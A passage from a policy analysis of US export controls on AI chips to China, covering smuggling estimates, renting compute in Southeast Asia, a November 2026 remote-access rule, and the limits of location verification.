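| Only 89,000 legal H200s, with smuggling at Epoch's 2025 rate | 769,000 | 480,000 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

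Grunewald's own figure for his forecast is six runs rather than 4.8 because he assumes fewer chips per run.

Smuggled chips make up a larger share of the stock than of the forecast because the stock built up when China had few legal ways to buy good chips. Smugglers filled much of the gap in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald expected legal H200s to fill most of it in 2026, but they mostly haven't arrived. His figure of 120,000 for smuggling in 2026 is also only a quarter of Epoch's estimate for 2025. If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace, they would have supplied more than 60% of what China acquired in 2026, rather than the forecast's 15% or less.

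The yearly flow is the better measure of what a new location check could achieve, because no check can recover chips already in China. But the stock limits how much the check can achieve against a government. The 1.3 million H100e that were not smuggled would be enough for eight Grok 4 runs if Beijing could gather them. A frontier run in mid-2026 might take 830,000 H100s, so Beijing would have to take control of about 63% of the unsmuggled stock, or 42% of the total stock including smuggled chips.

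Counting in H100e also understates the value of the newest smuggled chips. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips such as the B300, which no Chinese company can legally buy for use in China. Training Grok 4 would take about 66,000 B300s or 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and every extra chip in a tightly linked run needs connections and can break down. The gap is likely to widen, since McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027.

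ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules, according to CNA. If the companies used those cards to serve users and kept their best chips for pre-training, a 15% share of the year's supply could do most of the training that matters, provided one buyer held enough of it. A developer with all 120,000 smuggled H100e would have nearly three quarters of the computing power needed for a run like Grok 4's, or enough for 15 runs like Kimi K3's.

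### How a rented chip passes the check

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips abroad by signing a contract with a cloud company in Malaysia, uploading its code and training data, and downloading the finished model. The chips respond to every landmark server on time, and the registry lists their owner and address correctly. Only data crosses the border, and not much of it. At one byte per parameter, LongCat-2.0 would take up 1.6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line could send in under four hours.

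Renting grew because the export rules did not clearly forbid it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention selling the use of a chip as a service. Southeast Asian countries then rose quickly among the importers of advanced chips. Megaspeed also sold computing power to Chinese companies from Malaysian data centres, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A chip buyer like Megaspeed can pass a location check with some of its chips and fail it with others.

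Nobody knows how much computing power China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that companies keep for themselves, sales to China, and the computing power reserved for American AI developers. The lower figure adds up rentals journalists have reported, and she thinks the truth is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million.

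Even 670,000 H100e slightly exceeds Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Rented chips also come in larger clusters. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that one cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That would be about 625,000 H100e, enough for nearly four Grok 4 runs. ByteDance would need 2,500 grey-market lots of 250 H100s to match it.

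When developers can rent chips abroad, it is hard to tell whether they trained a model on smuggled ones. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. These patterns can indicate the type of chip, but a Blackwell rented in Johor would presumably leave the same patterns as one smuggled into Shanghai.

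### The new rules on remote access

Congress and the Commerce Department have both tried to close the rental route. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. In May, Commerce clarified that Chinese-owned companies need a licence to buy advanced chips even for use outside China (Tolomia, 2026). Neither step stopped Chinese companies from renting chips owned by others.

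A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses renting. Under its main test, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. By the chip-count formula, that many H100s running for 100 days could almost pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Flash, but they would supply less than a tenth of the computing power for a K3 run.

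A developer might try to rent 750 chips in each of many places. But the rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a unified whole, and splitting a training run between sites would probably link them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

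The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers in these five countries are exempt if their suppliers report the sales, but they must still obey the limit on serving Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

Enforcement depends on knowing the customer. An operator who doesn't ask who is behind a shell company can miss a Chinese developer, though a supplier must treat a data centre's failure to give satisfactory answers as a warning sign. Nvidia's own limit is much looser. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could therefore rent out nearly 50,000, more than 60 times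 the government's threshold.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress may grant such powers through the annual defence bill instead. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which contains limits on remote access, along with the Chip Security Act. Congress had yet to pass the bill.

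### Whether substitutes make verification matter less

Verification may matter less than its supporters think. Even if it stopped every smuggler, Beijing could release the H200s in Hong Kong, which nearly equal Epoch's estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Companies could also rent more chips abroad, and Huawei could sell more at home. Townhall argues that American controls encouraged Chinese companies to develop competing chips. That argument is stronger for the long term than for the next year or two, because Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity and already has more customers than it can supply.

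The substitutes are also harder to get than in the spring. Nvidia has stopped H200 shipments, the November rule restricts renting, and Beijing is still limiting imports. Each of these raises the value of a smuggled chip and of stopping it. If the rental rule works, some companies that used to rent in Malaysia will probably look for smuggled chips instead. The Indian Express reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His comment suggests that Tencent can't easily replace what it rents. Under current policy, r is probably well below 1 for private companies, though a policy change in Beijing or Washington could raise it within weeks.

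Location verification may instead matter more, because it would make wider legal sales safer, provided that checks on customers also worked. The argument is most convincing for countries such as Malaysia. Nvidia has halted shipments to four Southeast Asian countries since the November rule, according to Tom's Hardware, so honest buyers there have a good reason to accept location checks in return for licences. The Commerce Department would also learn which sites hold chips and could ask the operators who their customers are. Customer checks would be needed because a licensed data centre could pass its location checks while renting to a hidden Chinese customer, which would add to China's computing power.

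Verification does much less for sales into China. Suppose Commerce licensed the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and wanted to confirm that none had gone to a military institute. A timing check can't distinguish two buildings in the same city, and American inspectors would need Beijing's permission to visit either one.
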